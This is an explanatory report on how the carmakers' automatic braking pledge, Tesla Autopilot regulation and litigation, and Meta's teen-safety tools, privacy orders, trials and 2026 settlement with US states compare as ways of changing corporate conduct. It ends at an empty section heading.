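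The last five companies met the target in the production year that ended in August 2023, which IIHS treated as the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that GM went from 73% to 98% in that year, Jaguar Land Rover from 75% to 99%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Porsche from 70% to 96%. The deadline probably mattered to these four companies, because their jumps were so similar and came just before it.

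Pressure from outside the pledge also helped. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports gave better ratings to cars with good braking systems, and insurers and regulators had been promoting the technology for years. Because nearly the whole industry joined the pledge, there is no comparison group for estimating how fast companies would have moved without it.

Automatic braking reduces crashes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the government, linked data on vehicle equipment to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states (MITRE, 2025). Vehicles with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for model years 2021–2023. Cars whose systems were designed to detect pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with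 them.

The pledge required a fraction of what the better systems could do. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. It did not have to detect pedestrians. In 2019, about 1,800 people died in rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, while 6,272 pedestrians died in crashes of all kinds. NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur at speeds above those the pledge covered.

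The pledge gave automakers until 2026 to put automatic braking on heavy pickups and vans, but it set no separate target for them. A company could leave many of them without the system as long as 95% of all the vehicles it made had it. In 2023, GM already met the overall target with the system on just 6% of its heavier vehicles. Stellantis was the last company to meet the overall target. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on December 2 that Stellantis had put the system on all of its heavier vehicles, as Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had done.

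### The rule that followed

NHTSA initially used the pledge as a reason not to regulate. In 2016 it said the pledge would make braking systems standard up to three years sooner than a rule could, and in early 2017 it turned down a petition from safety groups for a mandate. Congress overrode that decision in 2021 by ordering the agency to write a rule. The resulting 2024 rule requires much more than the pledge did.

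| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down modestly in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detect and avoid them in daylight and darkness |
| Coverage | 95% of each company's vehicles | All new light vehicles |
| Checking | Company reports, published by IIHS | Company certification, with government tests |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |
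| Deadline | 2022–23 for most vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA completes its proposed delay |

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. It argued that ratings and pledges leave gaps that only regulation can close. For example, when electronic stability control and rear visibility technology were part of the government's ratings program, only about 70% of vehicles had them.

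The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, sued in January 2025 to have the rule repealed. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) says the companies support automatic braking but consider the no-contact requirement "practically impossible with available technology." The association said only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests met the stopping requirements. It preferred the European standard, which accepts a system that makes a collision less severe. It also cited the pledge as evidence of the industry's good faith.

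The Trump administration has since moved toward the carmakers' position. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency said preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this an "unnecessary delay" and found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

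The new tests give some support to the industry's technical objection, but they do not show that companies would have fallen equally short with a firm deadline to meet. The deadline is still 2029, but NHTSA may weaken the requirements as well as postpone them, since it is also asking for comments on whether core parts of the rule are practicable.

If the delay goes through, the stricter standard will apply 15 years after the carmakers made their pledge. By then the pledge will have put basic braking systems in tens of millions of cars. It worked best where the technology was nearly ready, progress could be counted and each company's failure would have been public. It did much less for heavy vehicles, which had no target of their own, and for pedestrians, who are not the carmakers' customers.

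### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after cars using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The repair was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

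A software recall can reach a whole fleet in days without a visit to a dealer, but it is harder to tell whether the repair has worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, this one into the repair itself, after identifying about 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. That part of the repair may therefore be less permanent than a replaced ignition switch.

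The largest verdict over Autopilot concerned a crash from before the recall. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, together about 0.25% of its 2024 revenue.

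Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), citing Electrek. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. In March, a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems had failed in a Florida Senate committee. A state attorney general's office may sue a company over one product and defend it over another, as tobacco companies also found.

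Tesla settled several similar cases after the verdict but has not publicly attributed any redesign to the verdict. The more visible change came from a regulator. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026. Tesla had also stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States that January, but its motive may have been commercial, because it was trying to sell subscriptions to its more advanced system.

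Owners have had less success with similar accusations. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit undid a class action that accused Tesla of misleading consumers about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Without a class, owners would have to sue individually, and few would find that worth the expense to recover the price of a software package.

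## What moved social media companies before 2026: promises, privacy orders or trials?

Social media companies have made many safety promises to teenagers and their parents, usually without a numerical target like the one in the carmakers' braking pledge. Meta has also been under a federal privacy order since 2012, and in March 2026 it lost two trials over harm to young people. Its record therefore allows a rough comparison of how one company responded to each kind of pressure.

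### Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. These accounts are private by default and have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. Instagram sends teenagers a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day and mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

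No US law or court order required Meta to introduce teen accounts on Instagram, but dozens of states were already suing the company over harm to children. The announcement also came just before a House hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make platforms responsible for harmful design. In Britain, the privacy regulator, the ICO, said in *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024) that the new protections followed its own engagement with Instagram. Any of these pressures could have been the main cause.

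The important change was that the protections were on by default. Meta had earlier offered tools that teenagers had to switch on themselves, such as Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Internal documents shown to jurors in August 2026 showed adoption of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had written in December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. He admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed how few set them. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on the tools, testified that leaders did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that default protections would have noticeably reduced use of the app.

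### Did the promised tools work?

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes a test of the safety tools that Meta lists on its website. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, tested the tools with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group. Fairplay campaigns for children's safety online, and two of its partners were groups founded by bereaved parents.

The researchers tested 47 of the 53 tools on Meta's list. They set up accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and adult strangers, and left the teenagers' accounts on the default settings. They tried each tool in ordinary use and then tried simple ways to get around it. They rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if a tester could defeat it in less than three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described.

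Thirty tools were rated red, nine yellow and eight green. The testers could not get nine of the red tools to appear at all. The filter for bullying messages did not react even to phrases from Meta's press release about it. In March 2025 an adult could message a teenager who did not follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. The company later appeared to fix this.

Meta called the findings misleading. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the tools were faulty, because the researchers did not measure how often teenagers came to harm. Reuters confirmed some of the faults. Instagram had blocked searches for "skinny thighs", a term popular with accounts that promote eating disorders, but a teenager could still find such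 material by leaving out the space. Stone said Meta had since fixed the problems with search terms. Internal documents showed that safety staff had warned that Meta was not maintaining its systems for detecting content about self-harm and eating disorders.

In 2026, researchers at Northeastern and New York universities tested 86 tools on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. This time, they also failed a tool if a child was unlikely to find it. Of the 51 that failed, 34 were broken, nine never appeared and eight worked but were too hard to find, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Duffy reported failure rates of 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working as*.

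Meta objected to this test in more detail. It said, for example, that its prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment is not meant to appear when the two users follow each other, and that some warnings may not have appeared because the test accounts saw nothing sensitive. The researchers also left out parental controls. These are fair points about particular tools, but they are unlikely to explain most of Instagram's failures. About two-thirds of its tools failed in both years, though under different criteria, so the bad publicity in 2025 does not seem to have led Meta to fix most of them.

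The tools that worked were mostly default settings or the removal of features. Instagram, for instance, makes teenagers' accounts private, and TikTok gives children under 13 a version without search or messaging. Filters and reminders did much worse because users could often get past them with a misspelling or one tap.

### The privacy orders against Facebook

Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed to its first privacy order with the FTC after the agency filed a complaint in 2011. The order, which took effect in 2012, prohibited the company from misrepresenting how it shared users' data and required it to have a reasonable privacy program.

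According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began breaking the order within months. When people used an outside app, Facebook also let the developer collect data about their friends. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a notice about this from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it promised to end the practice, but it allegedly kept sharing such data with some developers until at least June 2018. Meanwhile, Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, harvested personal data from millions of users.

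Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty and about 9% of its 2018 revenue. But the penalty came more than six years after the first alleged breach, so for a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, it would have been equivalent to only about $2.7 billion at the time.

The second order lasts 20 years and mostly concerns how the company makes decisions. It created an independent privacy committee on the board and requires a privacy review before every new or modified product. An outside assessor must test the privacy program instead of relying on what managers say about it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify the company's compliance every quarter and faces personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

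In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken this order too. The assessor had found several gaps in the privacy program. Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a person had not used for 90 days, but some developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020. The agency also said Meta had misled parents about Messenger Kids, a chat app in which children could end up in group chats with people their parents had not approved. It proposed barring Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no significant gaps.

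Meta called this a "political stunt" (MediaPost, *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data*). In 2024, its lawyer told the FTC that the company disputed the allegations and that, even if they were true, the agency had no power to modify the order in this way. Meta says only the federal court that approved the settlement can do so. The judge at first found that he had no authority over the agreement, but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). In November 2026, more than three years into the dispute, Meta's lawyer was still arguing the point before that judge (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

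The 2019 order gave outsiders a way to check the company, and the assessor used it to find problems that the public could not have seen. But an order's strength depends on the agency behind it. In September 2026 a judge stopped the FTC and TikTok from scrapping an earlier order in a new settlement over children's privacy, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

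States can also punish the same conduct. New Mexico sued Meta in 2021 for misleading users about who could access their data, and in October 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion. Jurors had found 26 statements misleading and counted a violation for each person in the state who might have seen each statement, for a total of more than 43 million. The judge could have imposed up to $5,000 per violation, or over $219 billion. Legal experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said Meta has a good chance of reducing the penalty on appeal, because the state did not have to show that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it.

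### Suing over design instead of posts

Section 230 long protected social media companies from lawsuits over harmful posts. Plaintiffs got around it by suing over things the companies had made or said themselves. *Lemmon v. Snap* was an early success. Parents brought the case after young men died in a high-speed car crash. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast they were going. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap had built the filter and could have made it safer without changing what users posted.

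This distinction is harder to apply to a whole platform. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling thousands of cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, ruled on the disputed features one at a time. Families could sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a person's appearance. They could not sue over endless feeds, because changing those would have changed how the companies published other people's posts. But they could argue that the companies should have warned users about known risks, since a company can add a warning without removing any post.

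New Mexico used the same approach in a second lawsuit, filed against Meta in December 2023. The state targeted Meta's product design and its claims that its platforms were safe, and deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). A state judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in May 2024. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers also let dozens of states proceed with claims that Meta had deceived the public and treated it unfairly. She ruled without a trial that Meta had not met the notice and parental consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, according to Reuters' *Meta loses bid to dismiss US states’ claims that Facebook, Instagram addict* (2026).

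### The Los Angeles and New Mexico trials

The Los Angeles trial, which began in January 2026, was the first in which a jury considered whether social media had addicted a young person. The plaintiff, known as Kaley, was 20 and had used the apps compulsively since she was a small child. After TikTok and Snap settled, the jury found on March 25 that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent, in part by failing to warn her of the risks, and awarded $6 million in total.

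Meta had to pay 70%, or $4.2 million. Its 2025 profit was about $60 billion, so it made that much in less than 40 minutes. One juror said the panel wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

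About 1,200 school districts were also suing the four companies, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the companies' theoretical liability to them at almost $400 billion. In May all four companies settled the first of these cases, brought by a Kentucky district, shortly before trial. According to Claims Journal, Meta's settlement spared Zuckerberg and Mosseri from testifying, and the filing did not disclose its terms. The public therefore cannot tell whether Meta promised any safety change.

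Investigators in New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta posed as children on the company's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. In the first of the case's two stages, a jury found on March 24 that Meta had deliberately broken two provisions of the state's consumer-protection law 37,500 times each. The penalty was $375 million, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The state had sought about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month, according to Quartz.

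In the second stage, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. On August 6 he ordered the company to pay $567 million to address the harm and to make changes lasting five years. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, Meta must improve its age checks, stop overnight notifications to minors, hide "like" counts by default and file public progress reports twice a year. It must also limit minors to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. The order requires Meta to keep and strengthen the protections in Teen Accounts, so if the order is upheld, Meta will no longer be free to drop them in New Mexico.

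Biedscheid refused the state's request to ban endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. He wrote that changing such industry-wide features was a job for lawmakers, because an order against Meta alone could unreasonably harm its ability to compete, and might also violate Section 230 and the First Amendment (Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund to Abate*). Plaintiffs who use the design argument can therefore win money more easily than they can change the features they consider most addictive.

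The penalties in this case total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's profit, and Meta's share price fell by less than half a percent after the August ruling. PBS reported that the changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal, which the state's attorney general told Source NM could take "months, if not years". By the time Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on August 26 and agreed to alter its apps, neither trial had by itself produced a safety change that met the durability test.

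### Did lawsuits discourage research into harm?

Fear of legal discovery can discourage a company from studying harm. In September 2025, former employees told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research showing that child predators could reach preteens through its virtual reality products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the allegations "nonsense."

The strongest evidence for the allegation comes from a lawsuit by the District of Columbia. Companies can normally keep their lawyers' advice secret, but in October 2025 a District judge ordered Meta to hand over certain communications after finding that its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers to reduce its liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. According to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, the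 District's highest court left the disclosure orders in place in July 2026, but only because Meta had not met the demanding standard for overturning them at that stage.

Still, Meta kept collecting awkward facts. It measured how few teenagers used Take a Break, and safety staff were still putting warnings in writing in 2024 and 2025, when the company already faced thousands of lawsuits. Fear of leaks could also explain some of the restrictions. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, had given journalists and Congress thousands of internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The evidence suggests that legal risk influenced what some researchers wrote, but not that it ended research into harm. A law requiring companies to do such research and publish it would weaken their incentive to avoid it.

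### Child-safety rules abroad

Britain and Australia relied more on regulation. Britain's age-appropriate design code, which the privacy regulator enforces, requires online services to give children strong privacy settings by default. Its Online Safety Act also requires platforms to protect children from harmful content. Australia requires the largest platforms to keep out users under 16.

| Rule | Companies had to comply by | What companies did around that time |
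|---|---|---|
| UK age-appropriate design code | September 2, 2021 | Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, YouTube turned off autoplay for minors, and TikTok limited night-time notifications |
| UK Online Safety Act, duties to protect children | July 25, 2025 | Reddit, X and other services introduced age checks for adult material |
| Australia's under-16 law | December 10, 2025 | Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat and others began closing children's accounts |

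Instagram, YouTube and TikTok announced the 2021 changes within about three weeks, shortly before the code's deadline. The timing suggests that the code was a cause, although American lawmakers were also pressing the companies about children that summer. Private accounts by default were among the few Instagram protections that passed the later tests. The companies applied many of these changes outside Britain too, probably because such settings cost them little.

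The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from Australia's minimum-age law for social media. Meta criticized the law and paid for influencers to attend an Instagram "safety camp" in Sydney, but it complied. In January 2026 the Australian government said platforms had cut off about 4.7 million accounts. Meanwhile, Meta kept accepting 13-year-olds in the United States, where it faced far more lawsuits but no such law. A general change in the company's views would not explain that difference.

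The number of closed accounts does not measure how many children stopped using social media, since some had several accounts and others could open new ones with a false age. In Britain, interest in VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply when the age checks began. Teenagers may also move to smaller services that the rules do not cover.

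## What does Meta's 2026 settlement with the states require?

Meta's settlement with the states limits when and for how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook, and commits the company to pay up to about $17 billion. It is a consent judgment, so a federal court can punish Meta for breaking its terms. The strictest limits and about 30% of the money depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules.

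### From trial to settlement in eight days

Thirty-three states sued Meta together in October 2023, and 29 of them took the case to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. The court first took the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, which wanted about $200 billion in penalties. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the trial was expected to run through October. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta executive who had tested the company's safety tools, testified in the first week.

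Meta signed an agreement on August 25. The next day both sides asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enter it as a judgment, and she did so that day, although the court's calendar allowed responses until September 9.

The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by state attorneys general and Meta, describes more than two years of negotiations involving lawyers and technical experts. The trial therefore probably affected the timing and price of a deal that was already under discussion. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told reporters that Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial", according to MLex (2026). James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence emerging at trial and bills pending in California. Meta had also lost in New Mexico and at the Ninth Circuit earlier that month.

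Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the deal as building on the company's longstanding efforts to support teenagers. Some terms do continue existing protections. But Meta promised the new terms only in participating states and territories, which suggests that it accepted them to end the litigation. If it had changed its mind about what teenagers need, it could have adopted them nationwide.

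Fifty-one attorneys general joined the settlement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which made a separate deal. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

### Limits on teenagers' use

The table shows the default settings for users under 18. It draws on PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a marketing trade site's clause-by-clause account of the agreement.

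| Feature | Default for users under 18 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | Messages, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messages and settings |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between August 15 and June 15 | Security alerts; messages during school hours |
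| Interruptions | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | None for ordinary scrolling |
| Like counts | Hidden | A supervising parent can show them |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Blocked | Fantasy, parody and ordinary makeup effects |
| Personalized feed and autoplay | Still on | A teenager or supervising parent can turn them off |

The daily limit cuts off teenagers' access to the feed, whereas Teen Accounts in 2024 only reminded them to leave after an hour. Only a supervising parent can loosen the limit, and Meta must first ask the parent whether the change should last for a day, a week, 30 days or until further notice. The limit covers all of a teenager's linked accounts. Meta must also look for unlinked ones by comparing devices, phone numbers and email addresses.

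Because the limit exempts long videos, a teenager who has used up two hours on short clips can keep watching videos of 22 minutes or more. This gives Meta a reason to get teenagers interested in long videos, though it cannot suggest them at the moment the limit takes effect.

The personalized feed, which many critics consider the most addictive feature, stays on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center, pointed out that few young people use optional safety tools, and that fewer than 1% of Meta's young users in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision. Low enrollment should keep the time limits in place for most teenagers, since they cannot loosen them without a supervising parent, but it also means that few parents will switch off the feed.

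Other terms make existing practices mandatory. For example, Meta must keep its content restrictions for teenagers in the participating states. It must also answer at least 90% of teenagers' reports in English or Spanish of potentially harmful content within six hours.

The settlement required little of this to be in place by early December 2026. Meta must add the interruptions and the choice of a chronological feed by late December, and the general deadline for product changes is late February 2027.

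### Telling teenagers from adults

The limits only help teenagers whom Meta recognizes as teenagers. By late August 2027, it must apply some form of age assurance to every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states. The settlement also sets maximum error rates, according to clauses quoted by EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes it. A commercial method may mistake at most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods may misclassify up to 7% and 14% of these groups in the first year, and up to 5% and 10% in the second.

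A check of one million 13- to 15-year-olds could meet the 3% limit and still leave 30,000 of them with adult accounts. The real number could be higher, because the limits don't count teenagers who trick the system. Meta must make this harder by allowing only three attempts per method in 24 hours and checking again when someone's behavior suggests they are a teenager with an adult account.

An accredited outside firm has to test each method every year. If Meta uses a certified commercial method as the vendor intended, Meta is presumed to have complied with the accuracy rules. The presumption doesn't cover Meta's own methods, which gives the company a reason to buy a more accurate product from someone else.

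The settlement does not limit how often Meta may mistake adults for teenagers. Adults can appeal, but EFF objects that everyone has to undergo an age check that threatens privacy and anonymity. Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age after 14 days, although those who say they are adults receive only some of the protections for teenagers.

Meta must also build a model to find children under 13, who are not supposed to have accounts. Meta sets its own yearly target for removing them, and an auditor reports on whether the target is reasonable. In return, the attorneys general gave up child-privacy claims over the data Meta uses to detect these children, but they can still sue if Meta uses the data for advertising.

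### How the states can enforce the terms

A bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices oversees the agreement for the states. The committee and Meta had until October 26, 2026 to agree on an independent auditor, paid by Meta. Any disagreement over the choice goes to the agreement's dispute procedure. The committee, Meta and the auditor then have 90 days to agree on how the auditor will measure compliance. If they cannot agree, the auditor decides.

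The auditor can interview staff and examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents. Meta can withhold legally privileged material, but it must describe what it has left out and why. If the auditor and Meta disagree about access, the question goes first to Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer, then to the state committee and finally to dispute resolution.

Each report covers four quarters. Meta sees a draft within 30 days of the end of the period. It then has 30 days to comment, and the auditor finishes the report 30 days after that. If the auditor identifies a serious weakness, Meta has 30 days to write a plan for correcting it. The auditor must approve the plan, and Meta must begin carrying it out, within 90 days. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

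The public will see only a summary of each report, and the first will come out in late 2027 at the earliest. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Researchers would then have to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing the data behind them.

A state that believes Meta has broken the agreement can ask the court to enforce it. The state normally has to use the dispute procedure first, but it can act immediately if it sees an urgent threat to public health or safety. The agreement also bans misleading statements about safety features for teenagers. This ban is harder to enforce because a majority of the state committee must consent and Meta gets 30 days' notice. The audit doesn't cover the ban either, which is odd because many of Meta's advertised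 safety tools failed when researchers tried them.

The terms expire at different times:

- The daily limit and night block last five years, so they could end by late February 2032.
- The auditor leaves 120 days after finishing the fifth yearly report.
- Most other duties last until August 2036, and the court keeps the power to enforce or modify them until then.

For the last few years the states will therefore have to find violations, such as a weaker age check, without an auditor.

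Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement sets no standard of care for other cases, and it can be used as evidence only to interpret or enforce it. It gives private individuals no right to enforce it, so a parent whose child gets around the night block can complain to an attorney general but cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement.

Families and school districts can still pursue their own claims. The yearly tests and audits may help them, because their lawyers could seek the records through discovery. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta could resist on grounds such as confidentiality or relevance.

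Meta also said it would set up an independent foundation for research on social media and share data from consenting users with it. This could be the most useful measure for learning whether the settlement works. However, PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the judgment or the settlement agreement, so it remains a voluntary commitment that Meta can drop.

### What Meta will pay

News reports gave several totals for the settlement, mostly because they included different payments.

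| Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | Ten installments for the 51 jurisdictions, with $11.66 billion guaranteed and $5.02 billion conditional |
| $17.1 billion | The installments plus $459 million for privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica |
| $17.2 billion | All of the above plus $75 million for the states' legal costs |
| $18 billion | The installments plus as much as $1.335 billion for Texas |

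The published documents don't show how Meta reached its figure of $18 billion, but adding the Texas money to the installments gives the same total. Texas is guaranteed $1.05 billion, which brings the guaranteed part to the $12.7 billion that Meta reported. The rest of the Texas money depends on YouTube and TikTok, and brings the conditional part to Meta's $5.3 billion.

Rossini (2026) calculated in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that even the full amount is only about 1% of the revenue Meta expects over the decade. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* puts each year's payment at roughly ten days of profit. Paying in installments reduces the cost further. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for the deterrence model, the guaranteed installments are worth about $8.3 billion today.

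The design changes could cost Meta more than the payments if teenagers spend much less time on its apps. Meta has not published an estimate of that loss. It told investors to expect a legal charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and left its other July forecasts unchanged.

### Why the terms depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. Meta would then lose advertising revenue, and the teenager might be no safer, so both Meta and the states want Meta's rivals to accept the same limits.

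The agreement calls this "Industry-Wide Adoption". It occurs when Snap, TikTok and YouTube all have equivalent time limits and night blocks. Each company can meet this requirement by signing a binding agreement with the state, by becoming subject to a law that requires the limits, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify them. Each also needs age checks at least as strict as Meta's and at least five years of outside audits. The same conditions apply to a new social media app once it has 5 million American teenage users a month who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. They don't apply to AI chatbots, even if teenagers switch to them.

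If all the companies qualify, Meta's night block expands to 10 p.m. through 7 a.m. The daily limit becomes one hour per app, while the limit for both apps together stays at two hours. A teenager who uses only Instagram would therefore lose an hour, but one who splits the time equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. The time limits would also last for the full ten years instead of five.

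Meta's conditional payments depend on a second test, the "Contingent Monetary Payment Trigger". This test requires Industry-Wide Adoption. It also requires each of the three rivals whose annual profits exceed $10 billion to owe the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state. A settlement with a group of states can also satisfy the test. New Jersey, for example, is guaranteed about $526 million from Meta and could receive $752 million. To collect the other $226 million, it needs all three rivals to adopt the limits and each one above the profit threshold to owe it at least $226 million. Meta's announcement names YouTube and TikTok as the companies that must pay. If New Jersey has not met the test after ten years, Meta keeps the money.

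Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. The 1998 tobacco agreement came close, but the states passed laws to bind the companies that had not signed it. Legislators debate laws in public, unlike settlements, which attorneys general negotiate in private.

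The settlement also requires a participating state to offer Meta comparable relief if the state settles with Snap, TikTok or YouTube on milder terms for age checks, time limits or oversight. If Meta accepts stricter time limits in another state during a two-year period, the participating states get those limits too.

Swift (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* that the three companies had still not commented two days after the settlement. TikTok had just tried to end court oversight of its privacy practices through the federal deal described in Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026).

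In September TikTok settled with Alabama, which was about to take it to trial. Some of the wording is identical to that in Meta's agreement, but Keller calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" in comparison. Alabama receives $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

Alabama also signed the Meta agreement, so it has conflicting incentives. It gets more of TikTok's money if other states accept TikTok's deal, but more of Meta's money only if TikTok accepts limits equivalent to Meta's. If TikTok's milder terms fall under the clause that protects Meta, Alabama may also have to loosen Meta's duties there. The states could avoid this by refusing weak deals, but each has its own budget and elections to consider.

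### How critics and supporters judge the deal

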